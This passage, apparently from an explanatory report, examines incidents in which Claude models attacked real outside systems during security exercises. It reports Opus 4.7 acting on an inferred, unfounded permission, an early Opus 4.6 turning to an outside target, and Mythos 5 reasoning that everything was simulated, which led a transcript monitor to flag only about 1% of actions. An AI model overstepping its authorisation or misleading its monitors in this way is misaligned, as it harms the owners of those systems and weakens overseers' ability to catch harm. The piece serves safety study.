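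Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack without calling anything simulated. When asked, it said that the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorised to access the system 75% of the time. On average it gave a 47% probability that the organisers had arranged for a real company to take part and 27% that they had built the system themselves. It went ahead even though it gave the remaining possibility, that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, an average probability of 25%.

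The investigators replayed the discovery with different additions to the transcript.

| Addition | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get round a login or scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

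More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model already believed it was, but evidence about permission made a large difference. The model's answer about reality was therefore correct, and probably depended on a state that tracked the fact, but that state did little to restrain it. The model acted on a mistaken belief that it had permission, which it had inferred from a shared name and a working connection, much as an agent might decide that a database is live because "prod" is in its name. A person would treat a stranger's system as off limits until someone with authority said otherwise.

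When the investigators asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that the authorisation did not. But while working, it raised ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

A fourth incident, which Anthropic has examined less closely, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work. It then attacked an outside system. The model never called the environment simulated in its reasoning, and 87% of that reasoning described the attacks as aimed at parts of the exercise. When asked about its authority, it always said it had permission. A search for models that call the real world fake would have missed both this case and the one involving Opus 4.7.

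### Why Anthropic still trusts written reasoning most

After an investigation that began with an error about stated beliefs, Anthropic says it still trusts a model's chain of thought and answers to questions more than replays or interpretability tools, because researchers have the most experience interpreting chains of thought and answers. Replays and decoders are more sensitive to the details of their setup and leave more room for interpretation.

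This is partly reasonable, since a sentence calling the internet simulated has a clear meaning, while a "real" signal from a decoder may have several. But experience with reading a sentence doesn't show whether the sentence reports what caused the action, which is where the July account went wrong. The replays are the best evidence in the assessment on that question, because they compare what the model does under different conditions and don't depend on believing what it writes.

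A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor, but detecting harm can also depend on it. One of Anthropic's monitors is a language model that reviews transcripts for sabotage and extreme recklessness. When it was given Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because it too accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. By contrast, the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it caused. It flagged nothing when given just the commands and their results.

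All of these figures come from Anthropic, which built the models and used its own models for much of the grading. It has therefore given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and staff to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR had published no findings from the investigation by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is also METR's work, but it relies only on Anthropic's August risk report, without the access that the investigation provides. The nearest outside evidence is from the UK AI Security Institute's separate incident, where Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often attacked when it said that doing so would harm real people. Anthropic has released the transcript of the PyPI run, so others with access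 to the model can repeat some of the tests and run the missing one, in which a fresh copy sees each result together with the original instructions.
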